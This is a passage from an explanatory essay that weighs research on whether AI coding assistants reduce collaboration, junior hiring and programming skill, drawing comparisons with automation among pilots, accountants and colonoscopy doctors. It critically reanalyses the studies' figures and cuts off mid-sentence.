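Maintainers with the free offer spent a 5.4 percentage point higher share of their activity on coding (12% in relative terms) and a 10 point lower share on project management (25%), which includes sorting and assigning bug reports and reviewing code that others have submitted. They requested and gave fewer reviews, assigned fewer problems to others, and closed problems faster. They also worked in projects with 17 fewer other people, compared with a baseline of 22.

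That last figure counts the people in the projects where the maintainers were active, so it falls when a maintainer spends more time on small projects, even if she talks just as much to the people there. The drop therefore does not mean that they had four-fifths fewer conversations.

The 10-point fall is also suspiciously large. Only about 16% of the maintainers near the cutoff who had the free offer ever used Copilot in the first year, compared with 10% of those without it. Project management took up about 40% of a typical maintainer's activity. Even if every one of those users had given it up completely, the average would have fallen by only

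0.16 × 40 = 6.4 percentage points

Copilot's users may already have done more project management than most. Maintainers of the same project also tended to qualify together, so one person's use of Copilot may have reduced the work of another who never used it. The projects on either side of the cutoff may have differed in some undetected way. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The reduction in project management also shrank, from 27% at its peak to about 8% by the end of the second year.

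Hoffmann and colleagues consider the shift good news, since maintainers often complain that managing a project leaves them too little time to code. But when a maintainer reviews a stranger's code, the stranger often learns something. If maintainers review less of this code, newcomers learn less from them.

The study covered July 2022 to July 2024 and an early Copilot that mainly completed code. It included only public work, and 45.5% of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the developer had no public activity. The results were similar for maintainers who used a company email address, which makes it more likely that something similar happens inside firms. But the study does not show how often people in the same office talk.

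AI can also increase the amount of reviewing some people do. *GenAI as a coding partner* found that open-source projects became more productive after Copilot's introduction, but that experienced core developers had more code to review and rework. This could be true even if individual developers choose to review less once they get Copilot, because a project receives more code to check when its occasional contributors all get it. Contributors may not learn much from those reviews if they pass each comment to an agent without thinking about it.

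### Working alone with AI

A manager might accept less conversation if people with AI did as well alone as they used to do together. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Cybernetic Teammate* at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned professionals to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. Participants spent a working day on real product problems from their own parts of the business. In the published version, which covers 791 people, individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it.

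The experiment didn't involve programming, and because the researchers decided who worked with whom, it can't show whether people with AI choose to work alone. It also measured only what people produced that day, not the later benefits of working together. When Ines and Tomas solve a problem together, each learns what the other knows, which may save them hours the following month. A company that replaced its pairs with individuals might not notice the loss of that benefit for some time.

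### How juniors learn what nobody has written down

Suppose Leila, the graduate who joined Ines's firm in 2025, has to send customers a reminder when a payment fails. She asks Tomas which database column holds the customer's email address. He tells her and asks why she wants to know. When she explains, he warns her that some large customers pay by bank transfer, that their payments look like failures for two days, and that the firm once lost a contract over a reminder.

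Leila couldn't ask about bank transfers, because she didn't know they mattered. Tomas told her because he was curious about what she was doing. She also learned that he was the person to ask about payments, and he learned that nobody had told her about bank transfers. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what a *transactive memory system*. As Annunziata and colleagues explain, people keep it up to date through repeated exchanges like this one.

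An agent could have found the right column in seconds. A good one might also have asked Leila what she was trying to do, and it could have taken the bank transfers into account if somebody had documented them. Firms can therefore replace part of what Tomas does by keeping better notes. But people often realise that a note is missing only when a newcomer asks them about it, and they don't find out if Leila asks the agent instead.

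Code review gives Leila a second chance to learn this. Before her change goes live, a colleague reads it and comments. If Tomas sees that her code sends reminders immediately, he can explain the two-day delay, and she can connect the rule to code she has just written. According to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers spend 10–15% of their working time on code review, and companies are starting to use AI agents to write review comments.

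Whether this harms Leila depends on what Tomas does with the time he saves. One developer in the Brazilian interviews had AI review each change before sending it to human reviewers. If the agent catches the misspelled names and missing tests, Tomas can concentrate on what only he knows. But if he approves the change because the agent already has, the reminder goes out early and Leila learns nothing from him.

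Juniors may still gain overall. An assistant can answer any number of basic questions and can explain a standard technique better than a busy colleague. A junior who asks it general programming questions and asks Tomas about the firm's own history could learn more from both, although some trials have found that people learn less with AI.

### Fewer juniors to teach

Juniors can't learn from colleagues if firms don't hire them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since August 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

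The 19% figure compares groups and covers other occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, as well as programming, so it does not mean that 19% of young programmers lost their jobs. It also can't prove that AI was the cause. As Brookings explains, studies like this compare employment trends with how exposed each occupation is to AI, and exposed occupations may have had other problems. Technology companies, for example, hired unusually many people during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

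SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found negative effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both Britain and the United States, starting in 2022. If hiring fell for most of that year, ChatGPT can't have started the decline, because it came out only at the end of November.

A fall in junior hiring would also affect how to interpret the interviews with senior engineers, because fewer juniors would ask fewer questions in total. Suppose a team has five juniors who each ask a senior engineer four questions a week. If one leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the total drops from 20 to 16, even though each remaining junior asks as many as before. The senior engineer may then wrongly conclude that AI has made juniors ask less.

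The effect on training would take years to appear. Imagine a group of firms with 600 senior engineers, 10% of whom leave the profession each year. The firms hire 100 juniors a year, and 60 of each year's group become senior engineers after six years, so the total stays constant. Now suppose hiring falls by 19%, to 81 a year, so that only about 49 of each group become senior. For the first six years, the number of senior engineers doesn't change at all. After another *t* years it is

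486 + 114 × 0.9ᵗ

Eleven years after the firms cut hiring, and five years into the decline, about 553 senior engineers remain, only 8% fewer than at the start. The number eventually settles at 486. A manager who watched only this number would see little reason to worry for a decade, and training replacements would then take six more years.

AI could shorten those six years by helping juniors learn faster, or it could reduce the number of senior engineers that firms need. If it does neither, each firm still has a reason to leave training to others, because training Leila costs money now and a competitor may hire her just as she becomes useful. But a firm that hires experienced people instead still needs somebody to tell them about the bank transfers.

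## What automation has done to skills in flying, accounting and medicine

Hiring fewer juniors would matter more if senior engineers were also losing their skills. Researchers have studied this kind of loss for longer in other professions, especially among airline pilots. Pilots, accountants and doctors have all struggled at times to do work that had been automated, but few studies tested the same people before and after automation.

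### Steering a plane and knowing where it is

On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and a flight management computer follows a route that the crew can enter before take-off. A third system warns the crew when an instrument fails. Without these systems, a pilot has to steer the plane, keep track of its position and notice faults.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these abilities separately. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator and switched off different systems at different times. These are some of the tasks and how often the pilots made a significant error:

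| Skill | Task | Attempts with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Hold the assigned course on arrival | 2% |
| Steering | Hold the assigned altitude on arrival | 10% |
| Steering | Hold the assigned speed on arrival | 15% |
| Navigation | Fly to a radio beacon | 6% |
| Navigation | Set the final course to the runway | 25% |
| Navigation | Take the right heading after abandoning a landing | 38% |
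| Navigation | Find the point for abandoning the landing if the runway isn't visible | 44% |

Even with the autopilot on, the pilots missed 8% of speed targets and 2% of altitude targets during arrival, so steering by hand made them only a little worse. They had more trouble with navigation, and only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a navigation error. They still knew how to tune the radio equipment, but some failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

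Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and made three instruments fail, one at a time. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what. When the heading indicator gave a false reading, only nine of the 16 diagnosed the problem. When every airspeed indicator was wrong, 15 flew in a way that set off the stall warning, which signals the wings are about to lose lift. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

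These results suggest that thinking skills fade more than hand skills, but there are no earlier scores to compare the pilots' scores with. The pilots had also practised the two kinds of skill differently. Eleven sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none practised navigating by radio beacon. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, avoids both problems. Its participants trained until they could fly well on instruments, stopped flying for four months, and then took another test. They could still handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at tasks such as remembering procedures and picturing the plane's position.

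Pilots may be able to keep their thinking skills by following what the computer does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounts for about 31% of the variation in errors between pilots (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think the poorer pilots had fallen out of the habit of checking the computer's progress. With only 16 pilots and one day of testing, though, the errors may have come from poor concentration that day.

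### Recent practice and long experience

A long career does not seem to protect pilots from losing their manual skills when they stop flying by hand. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator just after their annual licence check. They had to fly an approach by hand through cloud, with a crosswind and one engine shut down, and then abandon the landing. Examiners rated the flying of 78% of the pilots as "desirable" and of the other 22% as "tolerable".

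The pilots had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the past month. Those who had flown more kept a steadier speed during the approach (the correlation with variation in speed was −0.44), which matters because poor speed control contributes to many accidents in which pilots are flying by hand. Total flying hours did not predict how well the pilots did.

Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than hand-flying experience over a whole career. One reason was that recent practice was linked to 12 of his measures and career experience to only six. But the p-values in his tables show that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. With a two-sided test for both, recent practice is linked to five measures and career experience to six. His conclusion has other support, since only recent practice was linked to how steadily the plane flew. The other links were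 to how the pilots moved the controls.

Practice and skill may also be linked because pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more often. Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots reduces this problem, because long-haul pilots land much less often whatever their preferences. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found that long-haul pilots were worse at following a landing path by hand, and that recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

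### A skill one accountant lost and another never learned

When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years, which is called depreciation. Finnish rules let the company record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another for tax, so it has to track the difference. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish firm whose software had done this work for over a decade. In 2015 the firm switched to a more general accounting system, and its accountants had to do most of the calculations themselves.

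The people setting up the new system did not know everything the old software had done. They left out one function because they thought it was a luxury, but it had allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax reports to the right assets. Nobody did this for two years, until the accountants noticed that figures in the balance sheet did not match.

The study gives weaker evidence of lost skills than *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) suggests when it reports that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only three had worked with both systems. One had lost her skill at the calculations. The second had never learned them, because she started this work after the firm had the software. The third was their manager. The researchers didn't test what any of them could do, and some of their difficulties came from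 the missing function and the extra work.

The case is more useful as an example of the loop that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues later described, in which reliance on a tool hides the loss of skill. Neither auditors nor the tax office complained about the old software's reports, so the firm had no warning of this loss before it removed the software.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, some of which would later become cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

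Four Polish clinics introduced such a system at the end of 2021. It switched on automatically on randomly chosen days, so doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the clinics' records to compare roughly the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

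| Period | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study with direct evidence that AI weakens doctors' unaided performance.

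### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3% with the AI's help, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A randomised trial had found that this system raises detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the original rate to about 34%. Detection therefore seems to have fallen both with and without the AI. Either less careful searching by the doctors or a change in the patients could explain this pattern.

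The mix of patients probably changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the free time to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Some of these people may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. The reason for referral was missing from the records of more than a third of the patients.

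The computer scientist Venet Osmani suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this increase had left the doctors rushed or tired. This is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. If these replaced the suspended screening examinations, the doctors' total workload may hardly have changed.

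A few doctors also had a large influence on the result. The detection rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. They may have had an unusually good three months before the AI arrived. The rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. But only four of the 19 doctors raised their rate, so the decline was not limited to a handful of people.

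Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (about 0.06) and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six). These numbers are too small to rule out harm to patients.

In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors had reallocated their skills. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what they find. This would be a reasonable exchange as long as hospitals made sure doctors could still work without AI. But the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, so it can't show that such an exchange took place.

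Other letter writers pointed out that the study did not count serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the loss might be larger for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on earlier trials of these systems, which compared examinations with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at examinations without it, these comparisons overstate how much the AI helps.

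### A longer study that found no loss

A single-centre study by Okumura and others, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), had a different result. It followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, with and without AI. When working without AI, doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% continued to improve, and the rate for the others did not change significantly.

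Okumura's group suggests in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the stronger doctors may have learned from the AI and carried the skill over to examinations without it. But if doctors learn well from AI, the weaker ones should have had the most to learn, and they did not clearly improve. Doctors may also get better over three years simply by doing more colonoscopies, which could hide a small loss of skill caused by AI. The Polish doctors had far less room to improve this way.

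The two groups of patients may not have been fully comparable either, although the researchers matched them on known characteristics. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. These cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need AI to see them. Okumura and colleagues therefore think the patients differed in some way that nobody had measured.

The Polish study justifies testing for skill loss in medicine but doesn't establish that AI causes it. Lenharo overstates the finding in writing that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities".

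### How fast skills fade and whether they return

The clearest evidence of how fast skills fade is still the 1971 experiment, in which thinking skills declined noticeably within four months. But its participants had stopped flying completely. Automation usually leaves people with some practice, so their skills may fade more slowly. The accountants' case can't show how fast skills fade, because nobody checked their knowledge during the decade they used the software.

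The Polish doctors apparently got worse within three months, which is surprisingly fast after almost 28 years of experience. Osmani doubts that they could have lost a real skill in that time and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that relying on AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen may search less actively even when working without it.

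The Polish study can't distinguish a changed habit from a lost skill, because the AI was never off for long. A crossover trial could help by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then swapping the groups. If the doctors who started with AI recovered their detection rate within days of the swap, habit would be the better explanation.

The accountants regained enough skill to do the work. They read the regulations, took courses, and worked out the old software's methods by comparing its past reports with their own calculations. They solved problems together, wrote manuals for new colleagues, and paid the software's makers for advice on the hardest cases. But one of them now spent most of her time on a task that had once been a small part of her job. Their manager was angry about the switch but thought the staff had become better at judging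 whether a figure made sense.

For pilots, the link with recent practice suggests that regular hand-flying maintains the skill, though none of these studies retrained rusty pilots and tested them again. Practice also has to resemble the problem. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. This may be because the training covers only a few familiar failures. Likewise, a programmer who practises on short puzzles may not get better at finding a fault in a large payment system.

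### How far the comparison with programming holds

Pilots can still steer, but their skill at diagnosing problems, such as working out which instrument is wrong, has faded. Programmers depend mainly on this kind of diagnostic skill, for example when they trace a fault through a payment system. The fact that pilots can still steer therefore gives little reason to expect that programmers will keep the skills they need.

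The accounting case also resembles programming. A coding agent may take precautions that nobody asked for, such as checking whether the bank has already taken the money before it retries a payment. If Ines's firm switches to a cheaper agent that skips this check, she may not learn that it is missing until customers complain of double charges. Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding. The accountant who never learned the calculations has a similar gap in accounting.

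The comparison with colonoscopy is weaker. The Polish doctors still guided the camera, searched the bowel and decided what to do about each growth, whereas a coding agent can take over a whole task. A programmer who delegates everything may therefore get much less practice than those doctors did. But she often finds out when the code is wrong, while a doctor who misses an adenoma may not learn of it for years, if ever.

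Most of these studies also tested people with the machine switched off or gone. Programmers rarely face that situation except during an outage, since they can usually ask another model when the first one fails. They need their skill most when an agent is available but wrong. Casner's test with a faulty altimeter comes closest to this. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 13 diagnosed it, but 12 followed the false reading until they had strayed far enough from their assigned altitude to set off an alarm. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked another altimeter.

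Airline pilots also have to prove their skill regularly. Everyone in Ebbatson's study had just passed a licence check that included flying by hand, so even the weakest had met a minimum standard. Programmers usually face no such check once a firm has hired them, so their unaided skill could decline much further before anyone noticed.

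## Does AI assistance weaken programming skill?

Few firms test their programmers' unaided skill, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that last an hour or two. In these experiments, people who let AI do an unfamiliar task usually learned less, while people who used AI to explain things seemed to learn about as much as those who worked without AI, and sometimes more. The experiments were about learning new skills, and nobody has yet measured whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

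### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the randomised trial that *Vibe Coding* discussed under the heading of skill atrophy. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want a result unfavourable to AI assistance.

The 52 participants used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Ines might use Trio to request payment records from ten banks at the same time, instead of waiting for each bank to reply before asking the next. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

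Everyone first did a short Python exercise without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Shen and Tamkin told both groups to work as fast as they could.

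Finally, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find bugs, work out what pieces of code did and explain the ideas behind the library. They did not have to write code, because Shen and Tamkin did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores.

The group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the assistant may have saved slightly more time than the difference in averages. On the quiz, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic.

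The gap was widest on the debugging questions. During the tasks, the median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Some of these errors, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a task, came from misunderstanding ideas in Trio that the quiz also covered. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned to debug by fixing their own errors. This is plausible, although they had not planned in advance to compare question types.

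### How large was the gap?

People often report that the AI group scored "17% lower", meaning 17 percentage points (50% versus 67%). In relative terms, the AI group scored about 25% lower.

The figures also don't quite agree with each other. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, and

4.15 / 27 = 0.154

or about 15 percentage points. A chart in Anthropic's summary puts the average without AI at about 65%, which fits this calculation better than 67% does. The true figure is therefore probably 15 points.

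They also give the gap as a *Cohen's d* of 0.738. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores vary. The standard deviation must therefore have been about

4.15 / 0.738 = 5.6 points

The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person with AI about 70% of the time.

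With 26 people in each group, the gap is also uncertain. Its standard error is

5.6 × √(1/26 + 1/26) ≈ 1.6 points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, or from 4 to 27 percentage points. The assistant probably did reduce learning, but the trial can't show whether it did so by a little or a lot. An earlier pilot with 20 people had found a gap more than twice as large (d = 1.7). In that pilot many people without AI had struggled with ordinary Python, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about syntax before the main trial.

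### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
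| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Let it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 69%, slightly more than the people who had no assistant. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did this scored about the same as those who pasted it.

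These scores don't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood how programs wait for slow tasks could ask a good question about Trio, while someone who was confused had more reason to ask for the whole solution. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link, and an average based on two people is weak evidence.

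Other researchers have tested the idea properly, by randomly assigning learners to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments in various subjects. Some gave learners a tutor that withheld answers, and others gave them written guidance or required them to take notes. Learners who had to do more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests in four of the experiments, and no better in the other two. How people use AI therefore probably affects what they learn, but by less than the table suggests.

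### Testing again after two days

One objection to the Trio trial is that participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. If the participants with AI had caught up later, or the others had soon forgotten what they learned, the gap would matter much less.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested this at the University of New South Wales. They gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in the programming language C, with either ChatGPT or a web search without AI. The students answered ten questions about the tasks immediately afterwards and the same questions two days later:

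| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Questions, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Questions, two days later | 39% | 52% |

The students with ChatGPT submitted better code but remembered less about it, and the gap was just as wide two days later. They considered 45% of their code their own work, compared with 81% in the other group.

Answering a question helps people remember the answer, so both groups might have forgotten more without the first test. The questions covered details of the students' own solutions as well as general programming concepts, and a student can forget how she handled an empty list in one program but still be able to handle one in another. In an earlier experiment with Python beginners, which Bergh and Vassar cite, AI improved the students' code and had no significant effect on what they retained, immediately or a week later.

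### Agents instead of chat assistants

The Trio participants had to decide what to ask and then move the answer into their program. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less involvement from the programmer.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent with 54 computer science students at two American universities. The students had 50 minutes to build a web page for a variation of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a deliberately limited chatbot, which could not see their code and gave only general examples of five lines or fewer. None of the students knew a test would follow.

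The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored much lower than the students with the chatbot (d above 0.8) on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as good as the experts' but understood less of it.

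Students who checked the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next request. But the careful students knew more about web programming to begin with, and even they understood their code less well than the average student who used the chatbot.

In the last part of the experiment, all the students used the limited chatbot to add features to their game, such as a reset button. The agent group did slightly better, but they started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the agent group did worse. That comparison isn't fair either, because it matches students who built a good game mostly by themselves with students whose agent built one for them, and the first group probably includes more of the determined students. The safest conclusion is that the agent group's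 better code and poorer understanding roughly cancelled out.

This experiment is better evidence of cognitive debt than of deskilling, because the questions covered only one program. If Leila's agent builds the payment reminders, she could still learn to program from other projects, but she may not if she uses the agent for all of them.

### Giving up sooner

AI might also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. They solved a series of problems, with or without an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

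| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could have the assistant solve those problems. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance (p =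 0.239).

In that second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI reported that they mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had the assistant but never used it solved 89%.

This last figure is a good reason to distrust comparisons between people who chose to use AI in different ways. The control group, which had no AI, solved only 77%. Ignoring an assistant can't make anyone better at fractions than not having one, so the people who ignored it must have been more able or more motivated from the start. The initial test did not show this, perhaps because it had only three easy problems.

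These experiments don't show skill atrophy either, because people don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The control group had warmed up by doing a dozen problems by hand, while many of the others had only copied answers. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They did not test whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

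If programmers react the same way, a developer whose agent fails may give up on a bug she could have fixed. But she has a stronger reason to continue than someone doing fractions for a small fixed payment, because customers are waiting.

### Longer courses and better results

An hour is also a very short time to learn a skill. Students on a course can return to an idea they missed, ask a teacher about it and practise without AI before the exam.

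*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. In three of the studies, students had access to AI for more than ten weeks. Students who learned with AI scored an average of 0.14 standard deviations higher on exams than those who learned without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47.

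That average combines exams taken with and without AI. When students could also use AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. When they could not, they scored 0.06 lower, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. AI therefore made no detectable difference in the unaided exams, which are the ones that measure learning. A large average loss looks unlikely, though a moderate one is still possible. The results varied widely between studies, and only four of the ten were experiments. All ten appeared between 2023 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about today's agents.

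The school mathematics experiment that Fan reviewed was about as large as all ten of these studies combined. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran it in Turkish secondary schools with two versions of GPT-4. The 17% loss among students with the ordinary version is a relative fall, whereas the Trio trial found a loss of 17 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes convert the 17% loss to 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the effect in the Trio trial. With the version that gave hints that teachers had prepared, the loss was only 0.01 standard deviations.

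Contractor and Reyes themselves found that AI helped students learn. In their 211-person experiment, which Fan reviewed, undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. In the latest version of the paper, those who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. They also wrote somewhat better essays without AI in the second session, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

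The students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. This may explain why AI helped them but not the Trio participants. The students' test covered facts and ideas, which they could learn by reading, so they lost little when AI did some of the writing. The Trio quiz included debugging, which people learn largely by making mistakes and fixing them, and participants with the assistant avoided most of those mistakes. If this is right, AI does the most harm when it takes over the part of a task that lets people practice the skill.

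Teachers can also use AI to prepare lessons without letting it do the students' work. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested AI-generated teaching material at two universities. Students who received it at TU Delft did better immediately afterwards, mainly on one kind of loop, but it made no significant difference overall at the University of Toronto. AI therefore does not reliably improve learning even when students still have to do the exercises themselves.

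### Developers who don't want to work without AI

Evidence about experienced developers is much harder to obtain, partly because many of them no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tried to update its well-known experiment from early 2025. In that experiment, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

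METR began a new round in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

METR collected data when it repeated the study, but it considers the results unreliable. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* exaggerates by reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate. METR thinks these problems affect only a minority of developers and tasks, and that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also put people off.

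Developers who are unwilling to work without AI may still be able to. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, but a programmer who could do the work well by hand would also want to save eighteen hours.

METR's results can't show whether developers have also become worse at working by hand. For the ten developers who took part in both rounds, tasks in the second round took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. Better tools are the obvious explanation for the change since early 2025, but AI would also appear to save more time if developers had become slower without it. Suppose Ines needs 10 hours for a job by hand and 9 with an agent, so the agent saves 10%. If she gets out of practice and needs 12 hours by hand but still 9 with the same agent, it seems to save 25%. METR could separate the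 two explanations only by knowing how long the same tasks took by hand in both rounds, but the developers chose different tasks.

### The missing study of experienced developers

No study has followed experienced developers' unaided skill over months of using AI, and Maier and colleagues list this as research still to be done. The Trio trial comes closest in that many of its participants were experienced, but it tested how well they learned a library that was new to them. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study of patent lawyers by Autor and others, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Experienced people may therefore learn from AI's work in ways that beginners can't, though drafting a patent is very different from debugging software.

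A study of atrophy would need many more people than the Trio trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly
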